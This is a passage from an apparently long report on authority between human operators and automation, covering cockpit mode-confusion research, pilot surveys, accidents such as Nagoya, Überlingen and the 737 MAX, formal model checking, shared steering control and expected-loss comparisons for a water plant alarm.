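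A 2007 eye-tracking study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens helps explain why pilots miss mode changes. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew for an hour in a full-mission simulator, which recreates a complete flight with its ordinary duties. They watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the mode display. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the system had changed it. Sometimes they looked at the display but didn't work out what the mode meant for the aircraft. A brighter label might get more pilots to look at the display, but it wouldn't help them understand the mode.

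Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, studied the same question on the Airbus A320, a more highly automated aircraft than the 737-300, in another full-mission simulation. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and the newer design seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to intervene too late, or not at all, when the aircraft did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest this may be because its systems act more independently and are more closely connected.

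Early research on mode errors mostly involved devices such as word processors, where nothing goes wrong until the user presses a key. In an aircraft that can fly a long sequence by itself, a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing. She is then in much the same position as an operator with a timed veto, except that she may not know there is anything to veto.

### A display that names the manoeuvre

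In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) tested for NASA whether a clearer display would help pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 avoid misreading modes. The aircraft's software used 289 rules to select modes and targets for climbs and descents, but the existing display mainly showed which control the software was using. For instance, "PITCH" and "IDLE" meant that the angle of the nose controlled the speed while the engines idled.

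Those two words covered different situations. Sometimes air traffic control had kept the aircraft high for too long, and the system was descending fast to get back to its planned path. At other times the planned path had turned out too steep, and the system was holding its speed until the path became shallower. Only the target speed on the display differed. The new display labelled the first situation "LATE DESCENT" and the second "DESCENT OVERSPEED".

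Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. One group had the new display and a computer-based lesson on the system's logic, another had the lesson and the old display, and a baseline group had only the old display. The experimenters stopped the simulator at eight points and asked what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. The pilots also predicted the next mode display by moving paper slides in a template.

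| Group | Correct predictions of the next display | Correct descriptions of current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| New display and lesson | 91% | 83% |
| Lesson only | 86% | 70% |
| Neither | 79% | 60% |

The group with the new display did significantly better than the baseline group on both measures, although its pilots averaged only 604 hours on the MD-11, compared with 1,672 for the baseline group. The lesson alone made no statistically significant difference, but the study may have had too few pilots to detect an effect.

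The comparison was not quite fair, as Feary and colleagues acknowledge. Pilots with the new display had to choose one plain label for the aircraft's behaviour, while the others had to choose two technical ones. The questions about current behaviour also used the new display's vocabulary. Every pilot with the new display also had the lesson, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also measured understanding while the simulator was stopped and pilots were answering questions, so it doesn't show that busy pilots would notice more mode changes.

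Sarter and Woods discuss a more drastic remedy, in which every member of the team, human and machine, must agree before any instruction to the system takes effect. This would make surprises rarer, but they think it defeats the purpose of automation, because the crew would have to check work that it had delegated. Boeing researchers have proposed reducing the number of modes instead. Rosenkrans describes a design with only seven, named after what the aircraft does, such as "CLIMB". With fewer modes, the crew has less to learn and monitor, and doesn't have to approve anything extra.

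### How often mode errors happen, and what they cost

Simulator experiments cannot show how often mode errors occur in airline service, because the experimenters deliberately create the situations in which they are likely. For any one situation, the chance that a flight ends in harm is:

P(situation arises) × P(pilot makes the error) × P(nobody corrects it in time)

The experiments mostly help estimate the middle term, and only roughly. The pilots were volunteers, but even in a random sample of 20, 16 wrong answers would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

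Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 10,000 aborts its takeoff below 64 knots and that 80% of pilots forget the autothrottle. The error would cause harm in 0.8 flights per million if crews caught the advancing levers in time in 99% of cases, and in 40 per million if they did so in half. The experiment on the 737-300 is equally consistent with both rates.

The conditions could have biased the error rate in either direction. The experimenters told pilots not to hurry and prompted them with questions, which probably made them look better than they would under pressure. But each pilot also faced unusually many problems in one hour, without a colleague who was free to point out mistakes.

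Woods and Sarter report that breakdowns of this kind occur in service, mostly without significant consequences, though a few have contributed to accidents. They credit pilots and airlines for limiting the harm by avoiding certain modes, writing policies and warning one another about awkward features. A good safety record may therefore owe more to the skill of the people compensating for the design than to the design itself. A hospital or water company that copied the automation without similarly trained and experienced staff could not count on the same record.

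## Pilot surveys and accident investigations: who could overrule whom

Two surveys asked airline pilots how often automation confuses them in ordinary flying. In *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022) surveyed 145 pilots, who reported an average of two mode confusions in their last year of flying. A third of them reported none. In the Netherlands, de Boer and Hurts asked 200 pilots a broader question for *Automation surprise*, how often they wondered what the automation was doing, and found that it happened about three times a year.

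The Dutch pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per hundred flights. De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise*, which uses the same survey, reports that 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and that only one damaged it. In Brazil, 81 of the 145 answers described no effect on the flight, 40 described a correction to the climb or descent, and 12 described an unstable or abandoned approach.

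Pilots caught the problem themselves in 89% of the Dutch cases and 81% of the Brazilian ones. Automatic alerts caught 7% and about 1%, and air traffic controllers caught none. Pilots could not report confusion they never discovered, and the eye-tracking experiments suggest that they miss many mode changes. The true rate is therefore probably higher than two or three a year, although pilots who volunteer for a survey about surprises may have had more of them than other pilots.

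The Brazilian survey comes close to describing a single fleet, because the researchers recruited largely through an association of crew at the airline Gol and 81% of the pilots flew the Boeing 737. Among pilots with more than 12,000 flying hours, 53% reported no confusion that year, compared with 12% of those with fewer than 4,000. This is puzzling because, in the written test by Mauro and colleagues, flying hours did not predict who could explain a surprise. Perhaps experienced pilots avoid awkward modes, as they did near the ground in the simulator, without understanding them any better.

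De Boer and Dekker also asked pilots what had caused their latest surprise. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the 180 events, and too much trust in the automation in only 38. De Boer and Dekker interpret most of the "malfunctions" as gaps in the pilots' understanding, since these systems rarely break. They may be right, but the pilots didn't give that explanation themselves. The difference matters for authority because a pilot who wrongly thinks the machine is broken has a reason to overrule it.

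### What accident files can count

The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) was prompted by a 1994 crash at Nagoya, in which the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. The review team heard complaints about mode awareness for every aircraft type it studied. The report also describes 24 accidents and serious incidents involving automation. David Learmount of *Flight International* counted 13 with Airbus aircraft, six with Boeings and three with McDonnell Douglas types. This doesn't show that Airbus cockpits are more confusing, because the team chose the examples and the tally doesn't adjust for how many flights each maker's aircraft had flown.

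In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG took a more systematic approach. It coded 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary pilot reports, and compared them with observers' records from 9,155 ordinary airline flights. Mode selection errors figured in seven of the accidents (27%). Pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter, and more than 60% involved a manual flying error. An accident can fall into several of these categories.

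The group's figures for equipment malfunctions show how easily such percentages mislead.

| Type of record | Share with an equipment malfunction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flights | 20% |
| Major incidents | More than 50% |
| Accidents | 15% |

Malfunctions were probably recorded less often in accidents because investigators listed only those that contributed to the crash, while observers noted malfunctions of any consequence. The difference doesn't show that a malfunction makes a crash less likely. The major incidents are also cases in which the crew coped. The 27% for mode selection errors needs the same caution. We can't tell from it how dangerous such an error is without knowing how often pilots select the wrong mode and land safely, and the working group warned against treating its percentages as frequencies in service.

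The observers' notes showed that crews who called out and cross-checked every mode change, as procedures required, still became confused, while those who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what a mode would do and told each other. Accident reports would have missed this difference. If the observers were right, requiring an operator to confirm each machine action protects her less than knowing what the machine will do next.

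None of these counts settles who should win a disagreement. Individual accidents are more useful for that because flight recorders often let investigators reconstruct who commanded what, and when.

### Pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya in good weather, with the first officer flying by hand. Someone accidentally activated go-around mode, which abandons the landing by adding power and climbing. The pilots kept trying to land, then engaged the autopilot, which raised the nose as go-around mode required.

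The pilots pushed hard on the control column, which would have disconnected the autopilot in any mode except go-around, the mode it was in. The pilots therefore moved the elevators to lower the nose while the autopilot moved the much larger horizontal stabiliser to raise it. When they finally disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed in place, and the elevators could not overcome it. An automatic anti-stall function then added power, which pushed the nose up further. The aircraft reached 52 degrees nose-up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

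In one sense, the pilots had final authority throughout, since they could have disconnected the autopilot by pressing a button. But the command they were using did not work in that mode, and when they found one that did, it was too late to undo what the system had already done.

European regulators had required this arrangement. According to Learmount, they reasoned that a crew might need an automatic go-around at the last moment of a landing in fog, and that nobody should be able to interrupt it except by deliberately disconnecting the autopilot. On aircraft whose certification it led, the FAA had instead approved autopilots that disconnect when a pilot pushes hard on the control column. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that let column force disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but this aircraft did not have it. The European authorities dropped their requirement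 in March 1996.

An autopilot should not necessarily yield to force every time, because pilots can override it without meaning to. An accident list published by MITRE, an American research organisation, includes the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 near Miami. While the crew were absorbed in a landing-gear problem, a light, unintended force on the control wheel switched off the function holding their altitude. They didn't hear the warning, and the aircraft descended into the ground.

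In 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco after a similar misunderstanding, and three people died. The pilot had pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a hold mode that left them there. The crew expected it to maintain a safe speed and noticed too late that it wasn't doing so. The autothrottle let the pilot override it, as people usually want a machine to do, but it didn't make clear that it had also stopped maintaining the speed.

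The accidents at Nagoya, Miami and San Francisco support a rule that the system should yield to a deliberate command, ignore an accidental one, and make it obvious when control has changed hands. This rule is narrower than "the human always wins". Woods and Sarter treat such events as breakdowns in coordination rather than as human error or too much automation, and report similar patterns among doctors using computer-based equipment in critical care.

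### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working two positions alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on both aircraft issued instructions. These systems exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, and the Tupolev's crew received the instruction to climb.

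The controller, who could not see the automated instructions, repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him and kept descending, while the Boeing's crew followed the automated instructions and also descended. The aircraft collided roughly half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller or the machines would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. If both had obeyed the machines, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the Boeing. If both had followed the controller, who had given the Boeing no instruction, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the machine. When two parties must move in opposite directions, agreeing on whom to obey can matter more than which adviser is better.

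That agreement did not exist. German investigators found that the international rules, national rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system.

After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow the system's instruction even when a controller contradicts it, and that controllers must not interfere once a crew reports such an instruction. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse an instruction when one aircraft fails to comply. The argument for putting the machine first is that it updates faster than a controller's radar and coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. A controller can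 see other traffic that the system may not, but with half a minute left, avoiding the aircraft on a collision course matters most.

In most airliners, only a rule gives the system this authority. The system cannot move the controls, so the pilot could still refuse, and the arrangement depends on both crews having learned the same rule. Cities and hospitals could face the same problem when two automated systems coordinate and a person instructs only one of them.

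### Limits that hold and limits that give way

With envelope protection, the manufacturer decides in advance whether the pilot or the computer prevails when they conflict. Airbus and Boeing made different choices in their computer-controlled airliners. The table compares the Boeing 777 with the Airbus A320 when the A320's sensors and computers are working normally.

| Danger | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
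|---|---|---|
| Steep bank | Stops at 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick | Resists beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can force it further |
| Stall, from too steep an angle to the airflow | Stops short of the stall, even with the stick fully back | The column gets heavier, but the pilot can pull through |
| Overloading the structure | Stops at 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps up | The software sets no fixed stop |

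Inagaki and Sheridan compared these two kinds of protection, hard and soft, in cars. The argument for hard protection is strongest when a pilot suddenly sees a hillside. On an A320, she can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the software keeps the wing near its maximum lift without letting it stall. A pilot with a soft limit has to find the stall point by feel, while frightened, and may pull too little or too much.

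Defenders of soft limits argue that engineers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a damaged aircraft is better than a crashed one. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at roughly five times the force of gravity, far beyond the design limit, and landed the badly damaged aircraft. The example is fair, but it can also be used to support hard limits, because the crew had lost control while dealing with a failed engine and hard limits might have prevented the dive.

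Hard limits can also encourage pilots to rely on them. The FAA's 1996 review listed "possible overconfidence" in envelope protection as the cause of the 1988 A320 crash during a low pass at an air display in Habsheim, France. When sensors disagree or computers fail, an Airbus switches to a more basic form of control that removes some of these limits. This happened to Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, a pilot held the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, which the normal limits would have prevented. All 228 people on board died.

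In 2009, a US Airways A320 lost both engines over New York and landed on the Hudson River. US investigators concluded that the plane's stall protection had helped, because it let the captain fly very slowly without the risk of stalling. But the same software also weakened the effect of his final pull on the stick, as he was trying to soften the landing.

### When the machine believes a bad sensor

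A protective limit can trigger wrongly when the measurements it relies on are false. On 7 October 2008, one of three air-data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 near Western Australia began sending false spikes in the angle at which the wing met the air. The flight-control computers filtered out such spikes, but two that arrived 1.2 seconds apart could get through. The software responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

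The aircraft then responded to his controls, but people and loose objects had already hit the ceiling. It dived again less than three minutes later. The computers had overridden him for only a second or two each time, but the two dives injured more than 100 people, some seriously. Airbus later redesigned how the computers handled the data.

A second case lasted longer. In November 2014, two of the three sensors measuring this angle on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same reading during the climb out of Bilbao. The software compared all three and rejected the one that still worked. It then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back. To remove the limit, they had to switch off part of the air-data system, which made the computers revert to the more basic form of control. European regulators soon ordered airlines to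 give crews a procedure for this.

The Lufthansa pilots could therefore overrule the limit, but only if they knew how to cut off the information it depended on. That method works for a crew with time and an engineering department on the radio, but it would have been useless to the Qantas captain.

The 737 MAX did not fit the usual description of Boeing's approach, which is that the pilot keeps the power to override the automation in all circumstances. *Automation Surprise*, from the aviation site Avi-Go, repeats that description. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the aircraft flew at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

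On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with a switch on his control wheel. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. He countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

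The pilots overrode MCAS almost every time it pushed the nose down, but each override lasted only five seconds, and MCAS kept activating until they lost control. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had disabled this feature for MCAS, since pilots would naturally pull back in the situation MCAS was supposed to correct. Two cut-out switches would have stopped MCAS for good, but Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. The crew who flew the same aircraft the previous evening, with the same fault, had used the switches and landed safely, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

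After that crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the switches. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them, but MCAS had already moved the stabiliser a long way and, as at Nagoya, switching the system off did not reverse its last command. The aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to move the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They apparently restored the electric power to use the motor, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died.

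Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. When the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS had less authority over the pilot. It compared both sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. It could act only once each time the angle became too steep, so it no longer repeated a command the pilot had reversed. It also could not move the stabiliser further than the pilot could counteract with the column.

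The design also depended on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would recognise and correct the fault within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Pilots had an override on paper, but it did not meet the time condition for a real one, even with an expert at the controls.

Bad data affects more than one manufacturer and more than one design philosophy. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suffered an in-flight upset because its computers accepted measurements from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. Australian investigators found that the aircraft's documents did not tell the crew what to do. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that a cockpit should show pilots whether the data are valid and how to intervene, as well as what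 the automation is doing. The 737 MAX crews needed the information on data validity and intervention, but a better display would have come too late for the Qantas captain.

### A few seconds of machine authority

The strongest case for letting a machine overrule a pilot comes from fighter aircraft. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or fly into the ground while concentrating on a target. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It continually predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain and works out the last possible moment to escape. Just before then, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

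In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and his aircraft dived at supersonic speed while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive before he regained consciousness. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked their goals in an unusual order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and then prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until almost no pilot would still be delaying on purpose, which keeps false interventions rare. If it acted five seconds earlier, it would interrupt many low passes that a competent pilot had under control, and pilots would start switching it off. The pilot can also override it, which matters if the map is wrong.

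MCAS and the F-16 system both move an aircraft in ways the pilot has not commanded. The F-16 system intervenes briefly when the pilot has run out of time, then returns control. MCAS relied on a single sensor, intervened while the pilots were conscious and resisting, and activated again each time they countered it. The F-16's rule should carry over best to machines that can detect the last safe moment to act as clearly as a fighter can detect an approaching hillside. A chlorine valve in a storage room may qualify. Ventilators and traffic signals usually have no such clear boundary, so their designers would have to choose between early intervention, with more false activations, and the risk of intervening too late.

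### What "final authority" means in US law

US federal aviation rules appear to settle who has final authority in the cockpit. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break other flight rules as far as the emergency demands. In 2013, the working group similarly recommended that airline policies stress that pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times.

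14 CFR 91.3 works well between people. A pilot may refuse if a controller assigns a dangerous altitude or a manager wants the flight to leave in a storm. Another rule, 14 CFR 91.123, lets the pilot depart from a controller's clearance to follow a collision-avoidance instruction. But 91.3 does not require manufacturers to build aircraft that carry out every command, and the FAA has certified Airbus airliners with limits that no pilot can exceed in normal operation.

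So section 91.3 gives the pilot permission to act and responsibility for the flight, but the software may have control. The Lion Air captain was in command of his aircraft by any ordinary legal standard, but he was fighting a system that his manual did not mention. A law that gives a pilot final authority protects the pilot from being overruled by other people. To keep equipment from overruling the pilot, regulators have to write requirements for the equipment, as they did when they changed the autopilot rule after Nagoya and required changes to the 737 MAX software.

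### What the accident record leaves out

The Nagoya crew did not know which mode they were in, and pushing the column was a natural thing to do. It is easy to see that they should have pressed the disconnect button when you know how the flight ended. The working group noted that investigators usually can't reconstruct intentions and decisions with much confidence. An accident is therefore better evidence about which commands took effect than about what a reasonable pilot would have done.

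A hard limit on an aircraft, like the dose ceiling at the water plant, has to prevent more harm than its wrong interventions cause, but accident files contain most of the serious wrong interventions and very few of the correct ones. Australian investigators found that the Qantas dives were the only known case of that design flaw pushing the nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. If the same protection prevented a single fatal stall in that time, it prevented more harm than the dives caused. The accident files can't show whether it did, because a pilot who pulls too hard, reaches the limit and flies on may not report it.

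The same bias affects pilots. Investigators write hundreds of pages when a pilot wrongly overrules an autopilot, but when she rightly overrules it, the flight lands and the event goes unrecorded. The accident record therefore tends to make whoever had the final say look worse than they were, which is a reason to distrust arguments for human or machine authority based on a list of crashes. The working group found very few sources of data on what pilots do right, and data on cases where pilots rightly followed the machine are probably just as scarce.

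The F-16 system is an exception because it acts only when a crash is seconds away, so each activation can be counted as a probable rescue. Airliners would need a different method. Airlines now collect far more flight data than they did in 1996, and could in principle count every time a limit stopped a pilot or a pilot overrode the automation, then check whether the pilot or the automation was right. This would be slow because somebody has to judge each case, but it would identify the correct interventions that accident reports leave out.

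## Formal models of mode confusion and of when control should change hands

Simulator sessions and accident reports can reveal a confusing design only after engineers have built it. Designers can look for problems earlier by describing what the machine does and what its user believes it does, then having a computer search for places where the two differ. Researchers have also used mathematics to work out when control should pass between the person and the machine. The results of both methods apply only to people who behave as the model assumes, so their usefulness depends on how realistic the model is and whether anyone has tested it on people.

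### Comparing a machine with its user's picture of it

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) describes a method that uses two state machines, each listing the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. One describes the equipment, and the other describes the user's understanding of it, which an analyst can take from interviews or the training manual. Interviews vary from person to person. A manual doesn't capture any particular user's understanding, but many users are likely to share any confusion it creates.

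The analyst starts both state machines in matching states and works through the possible events. What happens to the user's picture depends on the display:

- If the display shows an event, the equipment and the user's picture both change.
- If several events look the same on the display, the user's picture changes in the same way for all of them, whatever the equipment does.
- If the display doesn't show an event, only the equipment changes.

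The analyst looks for combinations in which the user is wrong about something the task depends on. A visible event that the user's mental model doesn't include is also a fault. For example, the 737-300 can leave vertical speed mode automatically, which is a fault of this kind if the pilot has never learned that it does so.

Feary (2007), in *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification*, gives a possible example of two states that looked alike. In 1983 Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. Why it went off course may never be known, but Feary thinks the crew had probably armed the inertial navigation system without meeting the conditions for it to engage. The display looked the same whether the system was armed or engaged.

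### How an MD-88 climbed through its assigned altitude

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) automates the search for mode confusions with a model checker, a program that visits every state a system can reach and reports the steps that lead to any forbidden one. The paper builds on *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) and takes its example from a simulated flight of the McDonnell Douglas MD-88.

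The captain sets 5,000 feet on the panel, which arms an automatic level-off. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot begins to capture it by flattening the climb. Just then the captain turns a wheel to change the vertical speed. The autopilot drops the capture and returns to vertical speed mode. The level-off is no longer armed, so the aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet.

A simplified version of the problem needs only three machine states.

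| Machine state | If the captain turns the wheel | If the aircraft nears 5,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, level-off armed | Climbs at the new rate, still armed | Starts capturing |
| Capturing | Climbs at the new rate, nothing armed | Levels off |
| Climbing, nothing armed | Climbs at the new rate | Keeps climbing |

The captain's mental model has two states, "it will level off" and "it won't", and in that model the wheel changes only how fast the aircraft climbs. The program's search starts with the level-off armed and the captain expecting it. When the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, the machine starts capturing the altitude, and the captain's belief is still correct. When he then turns the wheel, no level-off is armed but he still expects one, so the program reports an error after two events.

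If the captain turns the wheel before the capture starts, nothing goes wrong, so a test pilot who tried the wheel only early in the climb would conclude that the design was fine. The model checker checks every order of events, including the one where the captain turns the wheel after the capture starts.

The captain had final authority throughout this episode, and the autopilot carried out his latest command. But that command also cancelled his earlier instruction to stop at 5,000 feet, which he had not meant to withdraw. An override that always works can still produce the wrong result if the person using it doesn't know everything it changes.

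One fix is to teach pilots about the capture state and make its label more conspicuous, though the eye-tracking experiments give little reason to expect that pilots would always notice it. Another is to change the software so that turning the wheel during capture leaves the level-off armed. This removes the error in the simplified model, but the model doesn't include speeds or distances. An aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet a minute with 200 feet to go has three seconds left, and may overshoot even though the autopilot is set to do what the captain expects.

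### Why the search needs a finite list

The proof checks every combination of states, so the number of states must be finite. An autopilot with 25 modes and a user's mental model with ten states can form at most 250 combinations. Adding ten independent on-off settings multiplies that by 1,024, to 256,000, which a computer can still check easily. Altitude is harder because it varies continuously. The analyst has to divide it into bands, such as "far from the target" and "near it", and may lose the detail that matters, as in the three-second example. A learned controller may not have a list of modes to check.

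Later work relaxed this limit somewhat. Rushby (2016), in *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 4*, turned to newer model checkers that can reason about unbounded quantities over a limited number of steps. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with a simulation of the pilot and the aircraft. In both approaches, someone still has to write down what the pilot believes.

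### Testing the predictions on pilots

Feary built a related analysis into a design tool at NASA. The tool counts features known to cause trouble, such as a button whose effect depends on the mode, a function that, once armed by the pilot, takes effect only when further conditions are met, and a button that sometimes does nothing. Feary compared the tool's predictions with the performance of 18 pilots, who had at least a private licence and 200 flying hours, as they operated a simulated television remote control and a simulated airliner autopilot.

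The count predicted well which remote control tasks people would find hard, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). For the autopilot tasks, the correlation was only 0.53, too weak to rule out chance by the usual standard. Feary suggests that the tool should weight some features more than others. It counts an armed function that engages immediately the same as one that engages much later, when the pilot may have forgotten it.

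The tool did much better at predicting which questions about the autopilot's next action the pilots would get wrong, with a correlation of 0.95, but this result rests on only four questions. Two of them had the same predicted difficulty, so 0.95 is the score for getting the order right, which would happen by chance about once in 12 tries. Feary had discarded two other questions, both about airspeed protection, partly because the protection engaged too fast for the experimenter to pause the simulation. The test therefore provides no evidence about the moments when software overrules the pilot.

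### When averaging two safe commands causes a crash

Even if both parties know exactly what the other is doing, they may want different things. A common engineering answer is to blend their commands:

applied command = *w* × machine's command + (1 − *w*) × human's command

The weight *w* lies between 0 (the human decides) and 1 (the machine decides). Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, describe a common version in which a robot guesses a person's goal from her joystick movements and gives its command more weight than hers only when it is confident of the guess. They object that this method depends heavily on the guess and on the designer's choice of blending rule, and usually has no stability guarantee.

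Blending also fails in a simpler way, because a weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Suppose a van 2 metres wide has stopped in front of a car of the same width. To avoid a collision, the car's centre must pass at least 2 metres to the left or right of the van's centre. The driver steers to pass 3 metres to the left, and the machine 3 metres to the right. Either path is safe, but with equal weights the car goes straight into the van. If the machine has a weight of 0.7, the car passes 1.2 metres to the right of the van's centre and still hits it. Every weight between one-sixth and five-sixths causes a collision.

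Averaging the person's command with the AI's can produce an unsafe command when there is a gap between the safe options. Without such a gap, averaging does not cause this problem. For example, if 2 and 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre are both safe doses, so is 2.5. But if the choice is to go left or right, climb or descend, or open or close a valve, the design has to let one party's command override the other's.

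### Whether to share control or take turns

Haptic shared control is the best-developed form of sharing control in cars. A motor gently turns the steering wheel, and the driver can feel it and push back. De Winter and colleagues debated this approach in front of their students for ten years. Abbink argued for sharing control, de Winter for trading it, and Petermeijer tried to settle the matter.

Abbink argues that a driver who feels the machine steering stays involved and notices when it goes wrong. In a simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers sharing the wheel stayed on the road, while all the drivers who had handed over control ran off it. Abbink thinks trading control, where the driver and the machine take turns steering, is better once manufacturers accept responsibility for what the car does, but that drivers should share the steering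 as long as they take the blame.

De Winter replied that a silent failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that the everyday benefits of sharing are small. On a narrow road in one simulator study, drivers averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with haptic guidance and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106. When a driver tries to change lanes and the machine steers to stay in the lane, they push the wheel in opposite directions.

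De Winter's strongest evidence comes from another simulator, where the automation steered around a pedestrian. In some runs the experimenters made it steer into oncoming traffic instead. From the results, he estimated how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right 99% of the time.

| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| The automation alone | 10 |
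| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

De Winter adds that the automation alone would still do better even if it were right only 75% of the time. For strong guidance, that can be true only if drivers crashed in at least 86% of the runs in which the automation steered the wrong way, which would mean they could rarely overpower it. Such guidance still counts as shared control, but it leaves the driver with little final authority.

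Petermeijer concluded that whether the driver and the car should take turns or share control depends on how complicated the surroundings are. On a motorway the car can often warn the driver well in advance, so taking turns works. In a city nobody knows beforehand how much time the driver will have to take over, so she should share control or at least keep her hands near the wheel. His reading of the evidence is sensible, but the curves he drew to illustrate it are hypothetical, and few experiments have compared the two arrangements using the same automation. Most control rooms have nothing like a steering wheel to feel, so for a water or power operator the practical question is usually when to take turns.

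### Deciding by expected loss

Inagaki studied that question for an engine alarm during takeoff. Up to a decision speed called V1, the crew can still stop on the runway, and beyond it they should take off even with a failed engine. Suppose an aircraft is gaining 4 knots a second and the alarm sounds 6 knots below V1. The pilot should stop, but after hesitating for two seconds would start braking at 2 knots above V1, which is too late.

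Inagaki compared the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if a computer does, allowing for false alarms and hesitation. He concluded that neither should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In 2012, he and Sheridan applied similar reasoning to cars that take over automatically. If a driver fails to brake, the car's chance of preventing the collision follows the same formula as hard protection against a lane change, and that formula doesn't include the driver's consent.

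The figures in this water plant example are invented. An alarm indicates too much chlorine in the holding tank. Four alarms in ten are genuine and the rest come from a fouled analyser. Closing the outlet valve on a false alarm leaves part of the city without water for a few hours, a loss of 10 units. Letting over-chlorinated water into the mains is a loss of 100. If the valve closes automatically at every alarm, the expected loss per alarm is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

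If the operator decides, the loss per alarm is:

0.4 × P(she is late or wrong about a genuine alarm) × 100 + 0.6 × P(she closes the valve needlessly) × 10

If she closes the valve needlessly for one false alarm in ten, her loss is lower than the automatic valve's as long as she is late or wrong in fewer than 13.5% of genuine cases. At her desk, she always answers in time and misjudges 2% of genuine alarms. At night, when she covers three plants, she answers only 40% of alarms in time. The table also includes a timed veto, in which the valve starts to close at the last safe moment unless she has cancelled the closure.

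| Who decides | Loss per alarm, at her desk | Loss per alarm, three plants at night |
|---|---|---|
| The valve closes at every alarm | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The operator | 1.4 | 24.9 |
| The valve closes unless she cancels in time | 1.4 | 4.2 |

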